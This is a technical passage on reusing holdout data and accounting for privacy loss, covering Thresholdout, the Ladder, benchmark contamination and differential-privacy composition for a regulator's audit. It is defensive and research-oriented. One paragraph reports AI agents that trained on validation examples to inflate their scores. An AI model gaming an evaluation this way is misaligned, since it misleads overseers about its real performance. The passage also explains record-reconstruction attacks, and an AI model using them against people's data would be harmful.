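At the start, the mechanism adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T and keeps the result secret. The regulator then sends statistical queries, each asking for the average of a function between 0 and 1. For each query, the mechanism does the following:

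1. If the budget is used up, it refuses to answer.
2. Otherwise, it computes the average on both datasets and takes the gap between them.
3. It adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 4σ to the secret threshold and compares the gap with the result.
4. If the gap is no larger, it returns the training average and leaves the budget unchanged.
5. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average plus Laplace noise of scale σ, lowers the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.

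For example, the regulator asks what share of claims came with translated documents. If the share is 11% in the released records and 11.8% in the log, the mechanism will almost certainly return 11%. The regulator already knew that figure and learns only that the log's share is close to it. If the log's share were 20%, the mechanism would return something like 20.2%, and nine corrections would remain.

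In a one-sided version, the mechanism reacts only when the training average is too high, or only when it is too low. This saves budget if errors in the other direction do no harm.

### Why checks that find nothing cost almost nothing

If the mechanism released a noisy average from the log for every query, each answer would add to the total ε. Thresholdout avoids this with the sparse vector technique, in which a comparison adds to the total only when its result is above the threshold.

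If one claimant's record in the log changes, every gap moves by at most 1/n, or 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 records. Raising the threshold noise by 1/n would therefore keep every gap that was below the threshold below it. With Laplace noise of scale 2σ, the original and raised noise values differ in likelihood by a factor of at most e^(1/(2σn)). The whole run of agreements therefore adds only 1/(2σn) to ε, however long it is.

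The disagreement that ends the run adds another 1/(2σn) to ε, and releasing the log's average adds 1/(σn). The total is 2/(σn) for each disagreement and 2B/(σn) for the whole audit, regardless of the number of queries. With the settings above, the total ε is at most 0.8. If the mechanism instead answered 1,000 queries from the log with noise of scale σ, adding the ε for each answer would give a total of 40.

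More queries still reduce accuracy, because they make it more likely that noise alone will push a comparison over the threshold. With these settings, 1,000 queries would typically cause several false alarms, each using up part of the budget. The regulator would have to accept a higher threshold or more privacy loss.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, every answer is close to its population value as long as fewer than B queries overfit the training set. The required number of holdout records grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, but the constants are very large. To guarantee with 95% confidence that 1,000 answers are all within 10 percentage points, their formula requires about 1.7 million holdout records for each disagreement in the budget B. For a million queries, it requires 2.8 million for each. They say the proof's settings are not meant for direct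 use.

The sparse vector technique is easy to get wrong. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, found that most of the variants others had proposed were not private. *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) calls the proof notoriously tricky to write by hand and presents a tool that verified the algorithm. A later machine-checked proof, in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024), covers only a version with queries fixed in advance.

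### The 2015 experiment

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on synthetic data similar to the coin flips described earlier. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 records with 10,000 normally distributed attributes and a random label, so no rule could be more than 50% accurate on new records. The analyst kept an attribute if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least 1/√n in each. The classifier then predicted the label by a vote of the k remaining attributes with the strongest training correlations.

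With an ordinary holdout and k = 500, the rule appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the analyst's test by chance, and their correlations on the holdout average 1.53/√n, so 500 such votes together give an apparent accuracy of Φ(1.53 × √(500/10,000)), or 63%. The holdout can't reveal the error because the analyst already used it to choose the attributes.

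With Thresholdout and a threshold of 0.04, most attributes' correlations in the two sets were close enough that the mechanism returned the training value, so the analyst learned very little about the holdout while choosing attributes. By the same arithmetic, the finished rule looks about 70% accurate on the training set but only about 50% on the holdout. This gap exceeds the threshold, so the mechanism returns a figure near 50%. For rules with fewer attributes, the gap can be below 4 points, and the mechanism then returns the training accuracy, which may be up to about 4 points too high.

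In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a real signal, with averages shifted by 0.06 towards the correct label. A rule using only these 20 would be right about 61% of the time on new records. Adding 480 useless attributes would reduce its accuracy to 52%, although an ordinary holdout would show about 65%. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues report in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that with Thresholdout the analyst still found a good rule and didn't overfit.

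The experiments show that the method can work with far fewer records than the theorem requires. However, the theorem doesn't cover the tested version, which used Gaussian instead of Laplace noise and a lower threshold than the proof requires.

### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard needs less information than a general audit because it only has to show each team's best score so far. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses this to design a simpler mechanism. The organiser sets a margin η and computes each submission's error rate on hidden data. If the error rate is lower than the team's previous best by more than η, the mechanism releases it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise, the mechanism repeats the old one.

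An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by η at most about 1/η times. A list of when these improvements happened and their values is therefore enough to reconstruct the whole transcript, so the counting argument for short answers applies. For k submissions and n records, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas the error of exact scores can grow as √(k/n). The hardness results at about n² queries don't apply because the Ladder doesn't guarantee an accurate score for every submission.

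Blum and Hardt demonstrate the danger of exact scores with a "boosting attack". It works like the coin-flip rule, except that only random guesses that scored better than half get a vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, the final entry would appear about 61% accurate under exact scoring, although it is no better than chance on new data. Under the Ladder, the reported accuracy stayed within the range expected for the luckiest random guess, which for 1,000 submissions is less than 3 percentage points above 50%.

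The version Blum and Hardt tested requires a new submission to beat the previous best by at least one standard error of the difference between them, so no margin has to be set in advance. They also ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings barely changed, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test shows that the Ladder does no harm in ordinary use, but not that it was needed.

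A participant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of records that guarantees a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also adds no noise, so it doesn't protect the privacy of the people in the test data.

### When the auditor is the adaptive party

Researchers can also avoid false findings by preregistering, which means publishing their analysis plan before they see the data. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, considers this too restrictive for most modern data analysis. With a reusable holdout, the auditor can follow any lead in the open data and needs the protected data only to confirm it.

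The open data don't have to come from the same population as the log. Dwork and colleagues note that their theorem holds regardless of the source of the estimates that the mechanism checks. The regulator could use last year's records, synthetic data or an informed guess, but each poor estimate uses up budget. OpenMined's mock data are useful for writing and testing programs, but using them as a training set would exhaust the budget within a few queries.

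Thresholdout has a more serious weakness when the auditor is looking for harm to a small group. In the previous section, a search through the log found a group of 1,250 claimants who appeared to have wrong flags on 6.8% of claims, when the true rate was 5%. If that search had been run on the released records, the regulator would now use Thresholdout to check the finding. Measured as a share of all 10,000 records, this 1.8-point error is only about 0.2 percentage points, so Thresholdout would confirm the finding with a threshold of 4 points. The threshold would have to be below about 0.2 points to catch the error, and reducing the noise in proportion would raise the ε of each disagreement from 0.08 to about 1.6.

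SparseValidate, from the same 2015 work, suits this task better. The auditor submits any yes/no test of the holdout, such as whether the wrong flags in one group are significantly above 5%. The mechanism returns the exact answer and stops after a set number of yes answers. If the regulator plans at most 20 tests and stops after the second yes, at most 210 different tests could arise across all possible sequences of answers. A significance threshold of 0.05/210, or about 0.00024, therefore keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, no matter how many groups the regulator examined in the released records. Like other exact short answers, these don't protect the claimants' privacy.

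### When the developer is the adaptive party

A regulator can also keep a test set secret and let the developer submit revised models. The developer is then the one adapting, and the regulator has to ensure that a rising score reflects a better model. Hardt describes the same problem in companies that repeatedly use one internal benchmark to decide which changes to deploy.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives explicit error margins for a version of the Ladder that reports only whether a model beats the best so far. Suppose the regulator has 5,000 hidden claims and allows the agency 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. With 95% probability, the measured error rate is within 2.4 percentage points of the true rate for the first accepted model and within 4.7 points for the seventh. The margin widens because more sequences of answers could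 have led to the seventh model than to the first.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that modify themselves and use the same benchmark to decide which changes to keep. Its method, REUSE, reveals only the decision and divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions. A regulator could likewise reveal only "pass" or "fail". The developer would then learn less about what to fix. The regulator would also have to count submissions from subsidiaries and contractors together, for the same reason that competitions ban multiple accounts.

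### How much harm reuse does in practice

Early studies of heavily used benchmarks found little sign of overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had used for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But each point gained on the old tests corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images in the new test sets.

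Blum and Hardt had pointed to many posts on Kaggle's forums that complained of overfitting to the holdout. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues checked about a hundred Kaggle competitions against fresh test data from the organisers and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, as Arora and Zhang recount in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021).

Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers who react only when a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Another is Bertran and colleagues' proposal that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, so they can encode little about the peculiarities of a test set.

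They tested this with AI agents that developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback. Results on the reused data stayed close to results on untouched data, and agents that received only one-bit answers did as well as agents that saw full scores. When the researchers gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Many of these agents trained on the validation examples, which no limit on feedback could have prevented.

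Recent studies of ordinary model tuning also find small effects. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such overfitting in about 60% of tuning runs. Bertran and colleagues note, however, that in a few of the other runs the chosen settings did worse than simple defaults. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) measured a very small gain from tuning directly on the test set for both image and language tasks.

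Language-model benchmarks may be more vulnerable because they often report many scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the Ladder's protection weakens when users can weight several criteria as they like. Each weighting has its own best model, so many more submissions count as improvements and reveal something about the test set. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k for k submissions. Once the number of criteria is on the order of log k, the test set must grow with √k, as it must for arbitrary adaptive queries.

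Allouah and Duchi also attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks. Their submissions were random rules for choosing which of two existing models answers each prompt. A final rule then combined the submissions that had done well. When the leaderboard published separate task scores for each submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the final rule falsely took first place in 95% of trials on average. With a single overall score, the figure was 49%. The final rule never came first on untouched data.

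The attack used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development encounters the problem. But a regulator who reports separate error rates for ten groups of claimants gives the developer similarly detailed feedback, so the reassuring results from single-score competitions are weak evidence about such an audit.

Developers can also gain from choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The defence is to count every version tested. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting method for a related case, in which developers tune prompts on benchmark items.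 The method fixes the shortlist of candidates after tuning, then repeatedly splits the items, using one part to pick a winner and another to score it.

### Reuse and contamination

In all these cases of reuse, information about the test reaches the developer's choices only through scores. With contamination, the test items themselves end up in the model's training data. The model can then recall the answers the first time anyone tests it, and adding noise to the score doesn't help.

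*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides direct evidence from four publicly available base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the item's complete question and reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did so for 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and zero.

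When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. The adjusted scores are not estimates of true ability. They may be too low, because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway, or too high, because the strict matching rule misses items that a model has only partly memorized.

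A regulator with a secret test set needs one precaution to limit what scores reveal and another to keep the test items secret. The Ladder limits what the developer learns from scores, but the items stay secret only if the developer can't record them. If the regulator sends the items to a model running on the developer's servers, the developer could have a copy of the whole test after the first run.

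## How is privacy loss added up when the queries are not known in advance?

Exact counts over two groups that differ by one person expose that person's data, as the differencing attack on Mr X showed. Many counts can expose almost everyone's data, even if every answer is slightly wrong. Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved this in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* for a database in which each of n people has one secret bit, such as whether a model flagged them. The attacker can ask how many people in any chosen subset have a 1.

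### Rebuilding a log from noisy counts

If the attacker has a count for every possible subset, each off by at most E, they can look for any list of n bits whose counts are all within E of the answers. Such a list exists, because the true one qualifies. For the subset of people who have a 1 in the true list and a 0 in the attacker's, the two lists give counts that differ by the size of the subset. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so the subset contains at most 2E people. The same holds for people with a 0 in the true list and a 1 in the attacker's, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E people. With 10,000 claimants and errors of up to 100, at least 96% of the guesses are right.

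Sending 2^10,000 queries is impossible in practice, but Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that runs in a reasonable time. It queries somewhat more than n random subsets and works if the errors stay well below √n. If a list of guesses is wrong about d people, its count for a random subset typically differs from the true count by about √d/2. For 2,000 wrong guesses, the difference is about 22, which is detectable over thousands of queries when the errors are only a few units.

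The attack also works in practice. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes its use against Diffix, a query system that adds noise to its answers. In the paper's simulations with 100 records and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4, the attack recovered more than 95% of the secret bits from 1,150 counts and more than 99% from 2,050.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that not every database can be uniquely reconstructed, since many databases may fit the same statistics. That is true of a short audit, because 100 counts fit an enormous number of different logs. But once an attacker has enough accurate counts, all the logs that fit are nearly identical. A better objection is that an auditor may be unable to select arbitrary subsets of people. Ten yes/no facts divide 10,000 claimants into at most 1,024 groups, which leaves many claimants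 indistinguishable from one another. But an auditor who can submit any program can select people by record number.

Dwork and Nissim, in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, reached the more hopeful conclusion that the noise has to be large enough to make the database useless only if the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of records. As databases grow, analysts may need far fewer queries than that. The mechanism then needs a rule that relates the number of answers to the noise in each.

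### Basic and advanced composition

Let D and D′ be two logs that differ only in Mr X's record. The probability of a transcript under D is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The auditor picks each query from the earlier answers alone, so this choice has the same probability under both logs and cancels when we divide one transcript probability by the other. What remains is one ratio for each answer. Each ratio is at most e^(εᵢ), whichever query the auditor chose, so their product is at most e raised to the sum of the εᵢ. This is basic composition:

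ε_total = ε₁ + … + ε_k, and δ_total = δ₁ + … + δ_k.

The proof works one answer at a time and does not assume that the auditor fixed the queries in advance. The tighter rules below work the same way.

The logarithm of the ratio is called the privacy loss. Basic composition assumes that every answer counts against Mr X as strongly as it can. In fact, some answers make D look more likely and others D′, so they partly cancel, much like steps in a random walk. Advanced composition uses this. For answers with δ = 0 and any chosen δ′ > 0, the transcript is (ε_total, δ′)-differentially private with

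ε_total = √(2 ln(1/δ′) · Σεᵢ²) + Σεᵢ(e^(εᵢ) − 1)/(e^(εᵢ) + 1).

The first term accounts for the spread of the random walk, and the second accounts for its slow upward drift. For 10,000 answers with ε = 0.01 each and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, basic composition gives a total ε of 100, while advanced composition gives 5.8.

### Zero-concentrated differential privacy

Advanced composition isn't tight for Gaussian noise. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced a version of the definition that suits it better, called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). It limits the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q and an order α > 1, this is

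D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q.

A mechanism M satisfies ρ-zCDP if D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρα for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every α > 1. Roughly, the privacy loss must be no more spread out than a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so large losses are possible but very unlikely.

An auditor needs only three facts to keep accounts in this form:

- A query of sensitivity Δ, answered with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, costs ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).
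- The costs of successive answers add up.
- A total of ρ guarantees (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), for any δ.

The same privacy-loss total can include other kinds of answers, because every ε-differentially private answer with δ = 0 satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the third fact gives a total budget of ρ = 0.0175. If 100 counts share it equally, each can use 0.000175 and needs noise with a standard deviation of 53.5. The table compares the noise each rule requires for the same guarantee.

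| Rule and type of noise | 10 counts | 100 counts | 1,000 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition, Laplace | 14 | 141 | 1,414 |
| Advanced composition, Laplace | 24 | 76 | 239 |
| zCDP, Gaussian | 17 | 53.5 | 169 |
| Exact formula, Gaussian | 13 | 42 | 134 |

Basic composition beats two of the more sophisticated rules for ten counts, but for 1,000 counts it demands about ten times as much noise as the exact formula. That formula, which Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, take from earlier work by Dong and colleagues, gives the smallest δ that holds for a chosen ε. With μ = √k/σ for k counts, and Φ again the normal distribution function, it is

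δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

The 54-count search in the benefits log needed Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 15 to stay within ε = 5 under basic composition. With zCDP and δ = 10⁻⁶, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8.4 is enough for the same ε.

A standard deviation of 53.5 in a count is about 0.05 percentage points when the rate is computed over 100,000 records, but about 11 points for a subgroup of 500. An auditor who searches for harm to small groups therefore shouldn't give every query the same share of the privacy budget.

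### When the auditor also chooses the accuracy

In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) pointed out a generally overlooked condition of the composition theorems. An auditor can choose each query along the way, but must fix the number of queries and the ε and δ of each one beforehand. A real auditor wants to decide these during the audit too. A regulator might continue until some count reveals a disparity, then use the remaining privacy budget to measure it.

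Basic composition still holds after this change. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* explains that, for δ = 0, it is enough that the sum of the εᵢ can't exceed the limit under any sequence of answers. But Rogers and colleagues showed that an auditor can't put the εᵢ actually used into the advanced composition formula. That formula gives a level that the privacy loss rarely exceeds after a fixed number of answers. An attacker trying to tell D from D′ can calculate the loss after every answer and stop when it is unusually high. This works because a random walk is much more likely to cross a level at some point than to be above it at one time chosen in advance.

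"Privacy Odometers and Filters: Pay-as-you-Go Composition" proposed two tools. A privacy filter starts with a total privacy budget. Before each query, it checks whether the combined privacy loss from that query and all earlier ones would stay within the budget, and it halts the audit if not. A privacy odometer has no preset total. It gives a running upper limit on the privacy loss so far, and these limits must all hold at once, with a small chance of failure.

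Rogers and colleagues proved that the odometer's limit must sometimes exceed the advanced formula's by a factor on the order of √(log log n), which grows extremely slowly with the number of records n. They add that the difference disappears when δ is much smaller than 1/n, as it usually is.

Their own filter and odometer were valid but overestimated the privacy loss. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) removed most of the excess. For the 100 Laplace counts in the table, whose total is ε = 1 under advanced composition, the 2016 filter would stop the auditor after 42, while the 2022 filter allows all 100. For a log of 100,000 records, the 2016 odometer would read about 2.0 after the hundredth count, while one of the newer odometers would read 1.08 if tuned for that point.

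For zCDP, the new filter adds up the queries' privacy parameters and stops the audit before the sum exceeds ρ. The proof uses a quantity that compares the privacy loss so far with the sum so far. This quantity doesn't rise on average, whatever query and accuracy the auditor chooses next. By the optional stopping theorem, this remains true however the auditor chooses when to stop. The sum is at most ρ when the audit ends, which limits the privacy loss.

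In *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, Feldman and Zrnic (2020) had already proved a similar result for Rényi differential privacy, which limits the divergence at a single order α. The version by Whitehouse and colleagues also covers mechanisms with a small probability of complete failure. For Gaussian noise, Smith and Thakurta (2022) showed in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* that a filter can add up the squares of the individual μ values. An auditor who chooses the accuracy along the way can therefore still use the exact formula in the table's last row.

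### A worked ledger

Suppose a national benefits log covers 100,000 claimants, all with legitimate claims. The regulator has a privacy budget of ρ = 0.0175, which corresponds to ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The size of each group is already public, so the regulator only has to count wrong flags. The model wrongly flags 5% of claimants overall.

The regulator repeats the earlier three-round search through the ten yes/no facts. A count with noise of standard deviation σ uses 28.6/σ² of the budget, which is about 0.13% when σ is 150 and 1.1% when σ is 50.

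| Round | Group searched | Counts | Noise per count | Budget used | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 100,000 claimants | 20 | 150 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 12,000 with a foreign first language | 18 | 75 | 9.2% | 88.3% |
| 3 | 2,500 of these with translated documents | 16 | 50 | 18.3% | 70.0% |
| 4 | 500 of these who filed on paper | 1 | 6.4 | 70.0% | 0% |

In the first round, the count for the foreign-language group is about 1,200, twice the 600 that a 5% rate would give. The noise is only 150, so this is a clear lead. In the second round, the regulator finds about 500 wrong flags among the 2,500 claimants with translated documents, twice as many as the foreign-language group's rate would give. The third round points to paper claims, with a count of about 250 among 500 people. But in a group that small, noise of 50 equals 10 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere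 from about 30% to 70%.

The regulator then uses all the remaining budget on one more count of the same group. The noise falls to 6.4, or 1.3 percentage points, and the regulator can report a rate of 50% with a margin of 2.5 points for the noise. If the budget had been split equally among all 55 counts, the noise would have been 40 each time and the margin for this group about 16 points. With Smith and Thakurta's filter, the last count would need noise of only 4.7.

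Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023) recommend this pattern of using little of the privacy budget on exploration and more on detailed analysis in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*. But if the early counts are too noisy, the regulator follows a false lead and may not have enough budget left to start again. If the effect in the first round had been half as large, it would have been only two standard deviations of noise, which is easy to confuse with the highest of 20 random errors.

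The ledger also tracks only privacy loss. A total ε of 1 is too large for the transfer theorem to be useful, so the regulator still has to account for the search that led to the finding when judging it.

### A separate account for each claimant

The ledger adds the privacy loss from every count to everyone's total, but most claimants have no effect on most counts. The last count concerns 500 people, and removing the other 99,500 from the log would not change the result. Feldman and Zrnic show how a mechanism can track each person's privacy loss separately. A count with Gaussian noise adds 1/(2σ²) to a person's total if the query counts that person and zero if not.

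By this accounting, a claimant whom the model never wrongly flagged has lost no privacy in the audit. A wrongly flagged claimant whose first language isn't foreign appears in ten counts of the first round and has used 1.3% of the budget. Even the wrongly flagged paper filers have used only 85%, because each has one value for each fact. The mechanism could keep answering queries about other groups for a long time, dropping each person from later computations once their remaining budget can't cover another answer.

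This method can mislead an auditor because the people in the group under investigation appear in the most counts and so drop out first. If the regulator keeps asking about wrongly flagged paper filers, the count of those still included falls from 250 to zero as their accounts run out. The mechanism can't reveal this, because each person's balance depends on that person's record. Feldman and Zrnic guarantee accuracy only for the people still included, so the answers describe the full log only if few queries count any one person. The method therefore suits a platform that counts different activities each day better than a regulator who focuses on one group.

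### Several auditors at once

A regulator, a university group and a claimants' association may all query the same log. Some of the mechanisms that answer them may keep hidden state between queries, as Thresholdout does with its secret threshold. An auditor could use an answer from one mechanism to choose a query to another before either has finished. Ordinary composition theorems don't cover this, because they treat each mechanism as giving a single answer.

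Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, were the first to study the problem. They proved that for mechanisms with δ = 0, the total privacy loss stays within the usual composition bounds even when the queries are interleaved. Lyu (2022), in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy*, extended the result to positive δ, Rényi differential privacy and zCDP. The mechanisms must draw their noise independently. Haney and colleagues showed that filters and odometers remain valid when auditors can start new interactive mechanisms and choose their privacy-loss parameters along the way, so one filter can control everyone's access to the log.

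With a shared budget, however, one auditor can use up what the others need. Separate budgets avoid this but protect claimants less if the auditors pool their answers. If five auditors each have ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, their combined ε is 5 under basic composition. Under zCDP, their combined ρ is 5 × 0.0175, which gives ε = 2.3 at the same δ.

When queriers have separate privacy budgets, collusion can raise their combined privacy loss above the sum of those budgets. *Cookie Monster* (2024) describes a system for measuring advertising in which each device keeps a budget for each company that queries it. The companies also hold some public data, which they use to design queries. When several companies collude, the proven limit on their combined privacy loss is twice the sum of their budgets. The limit falls to the sum itself if no company looks at the others' public data.

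A mechanism can also reduce what auditors gain from colluding if it gives them related answers. Suppose five auditors request the same count and each receives it with fresh noise of 10. They can reduce the noise to about 4.5 by averaging their answers. If the mechanism instead stores one noisy answer and sends it to all five, they gain nothing by sharing their answers. It can add further noise to the stored answer for a less trusted auditor, and this causes no extra privacy loss because it is post-processing. *DProvDB* (2023) uses correlated noise to limit collusion in a system for analysts with different privileges. It records each analyst's privacy loss and lets an administrator set limits.

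### When the budget runs out

When the next query would exceed the budget, the filter halts the audit. Haney and colleagues mention an equivalent rule under which the mechanism rejects that query but lets the auditor try one with a smaller privacy loss. With 1% of the ledger's budget left, the regulator could still get one count with noise of 53.5.

Dwork and Roth's warning that refusals can leak information doesn't apply to this kind of filter, because whether it refuses a query depends only on the queries' privacy losses, not on the records. Once the privacy budget is used up, the regulator can still analyse the answers already received but can't learn anything further from the log, even to check a surprising result. A sensible plan therefore reserves part of the budget for confirming results.

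If the agency grants a new budget for the same log, the guarantee weakens to what the combined budgets allow. For example, if it restored the ledger's budget of ε = 1 every month, the total ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ would be 3.6 after a year and 12.9 after ten years. At ε = 12.9, adding or removing one person's record could change the probability of an output by a factor of nearly 400,000. Describing the system as providing "ε = 1 per month" would be true, but it would leave out the privacy loss that accumulates for a person whose record stays in the log.

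New data can justify a new budget if it describes different people, because each person then incurs the privacy loss from only one log. The new data also gives the regulator a fresh sample for testing last year's findings. But many people claim benefits year after year. Someone with one record in each of ten annual logs, each with its own budget of ε = 1, has a total ε of 10 under basic composition.

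Merging the ten years into one log would be much worse for that person. Bun and Steinke proved that a mechanism with privacy loss ρ for one record has a loss of up to k²ρ for a group of k records, and for Gaussian noise this limit is exact. Ten records under one budget therefore have 100 times the privacy loss of one, and the person's ε rises to 11.6. To guarantee ε = 1 for each person, the mechanism has to treat all of a person's data as a single record.

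### Adding, removing or replacing a record

The guarantee also depends on which datasets count as neighbouring. Under the add/remove relation, one dataset has one more record than the other. NIST's glossary entry on *unbounded differential privacy* uses this version, with one person's data as the unit. Under substitution, the datasets are the same size but differ in the contents of one person's record. Feldman and Zrnic's individual accounts use removal, while Rogers and colleagues use substitution, as do Bun and Steinke.

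Add/remove and substitution guarantees protect different secrets. If a log covers users of an addiction helpline, merely being in it is sensitive, and an add/remove guarantee limits what an attacker can learn about whether someone is in it. In the benefits audit, Mr X's neighbours may already know that he claims benefits. They want to know whether the model flagged him, so the relevant comparison is between his real record and the same record with a different result, which is a substitution.

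An add/remove guarantee also covers substitution, but the guarantee is weaker because replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another. Pradhan and colleagues explain that (ε, δ) under add/remove becomes 2ε and (1 + e^ε)δ under substitution. An advertised guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ might therefore provide only ε = 2 and δ = 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ for Mr X's result.

Pradhan and colleagues also measured the difference on machine-learning models trained with differential privacy. Most software libraries for such training calculate ε under add/remove. They replaced one training record with another designed to push the model in the opposite direction, and tested how well an attacker could tell which record the developer had used. The strongest attacks revealed more than the add/remove ε allows, but their results were consistent with the ε for substitution. Weaker attacks, which could only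 insert a crafted record into the data, didn't exceed the add/remove ε when the models were trained from scratch.

A single count needs the same noise under both relations, but the choice of relation matters when a record can either raise or lower the answer. If each caseworker's finding has a score between −1 and +1, removing one record changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing it can change the sum by as much as 2. The replacement relation therefore requires twice as much noise for the same guarantee.

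The choice between add/remove and substitution also matters when a query divides people into groups. Suppose the regulator counts wrong flags separately for paper and online claims. Removing a wrongly flagged claimant changes one of the two counts, whereas changing that claimant's record from paper to online changes both. Under add/remove, the pair uses as much of the privacy budget as a single count with the same noise, but under substitution it uses twice as much. The ledger includes a separate privacy loss for each count, so its guarantee holds under both relations. If the guarantee had to hold only under add/remove, the first three rounds would have used 15% of the budget instead of 30%, and the noise in the last count could have been 5.8 instead of 6.4.

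## Does choosing queries along the way cost more than fixing them in advance?

If every answer gets its own independent noise, the composition rules give the same privacy guarantee for adaptive queries as for a fixed list. But a mechanism that receives the whole list before answering can often use the overlaps between queries to give more accurate answers than independent noise allows, for the same privacy loss. Choosing queries along the way reduces accuracy at a given privacy loss only to the extent that the mechanism loses this advantage.

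### What a mechanism gains from seeing the whole list

Suppose a log covers 1,024 days, and the regulator wants the number of wrong flags between any two dates. There are 524,800 such ranges, and a claim from the middle of the period falls in 262,656 of them. For Gaussian noise, the joint sensitivity of these counts is the square root of the sum of the squared changes that one claim can cause, which is about 512. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ under the add/remove relation, a single count needs noise with a standard deviation of 5.35. Answering all the ranges would raise that standard deviation to about 2,740 for each count.

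The mechanism can instead split the period into halves, quarters and so on down to single days, and count the wrong flags in each piece. Each claim belongs to 11 pieces, one at each level of this tree, so each piece needs noise of 5.35 × √11, or 17.7. Any range is the sum of at most 18 pieces, so its noise is at most 75. Ranges that share pieces also share the noise in those pieces, so their errors are correlated.

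| Noisy counts the mechanism makes | Number of counts | Counts that include one claim | Counts added up for a range | Noise in a range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every range separately | 524,800 | up to 262,656 | 1 | 2,740 |
| Every day | 1,024 | 1 | up to 1,024 | up to 171 |
| Every piece of the tree | 2,047 | 11 | up to 18 | up to 75 |

All three methods are factorization mechanisms. The query matrix Q has a row for each query and a column for each possible record, and each entry is the amount that record adds to that query's answer. The mechanism factors Q into a product LR. The rows of R are strategy queries, which the mechanism answers with independent noise, and the rows of L are the weights for combining those answers. The noise in the worst answer is proportional to the length of R's longest column times the length of L's longest row, where length means the square root of the sum of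 squares. The smallest value of this product over all factorizations is called γ₂(Q). For the date ranges, the tree shows that γ₂(Q) is at most √11 × √18, or about 14.

*Online Matrix Factorization, Online Private Query Release, and Online Discrepancy Minimization* (Nikolov, Tang and Ullman, 2026) explains that a computer can find the best factorization efficiently if it has the whole matrix. It also cites a proof by Edmonds, Nikolov and Ullman that no differentially private mechanism does substantially better on large enough datasets.

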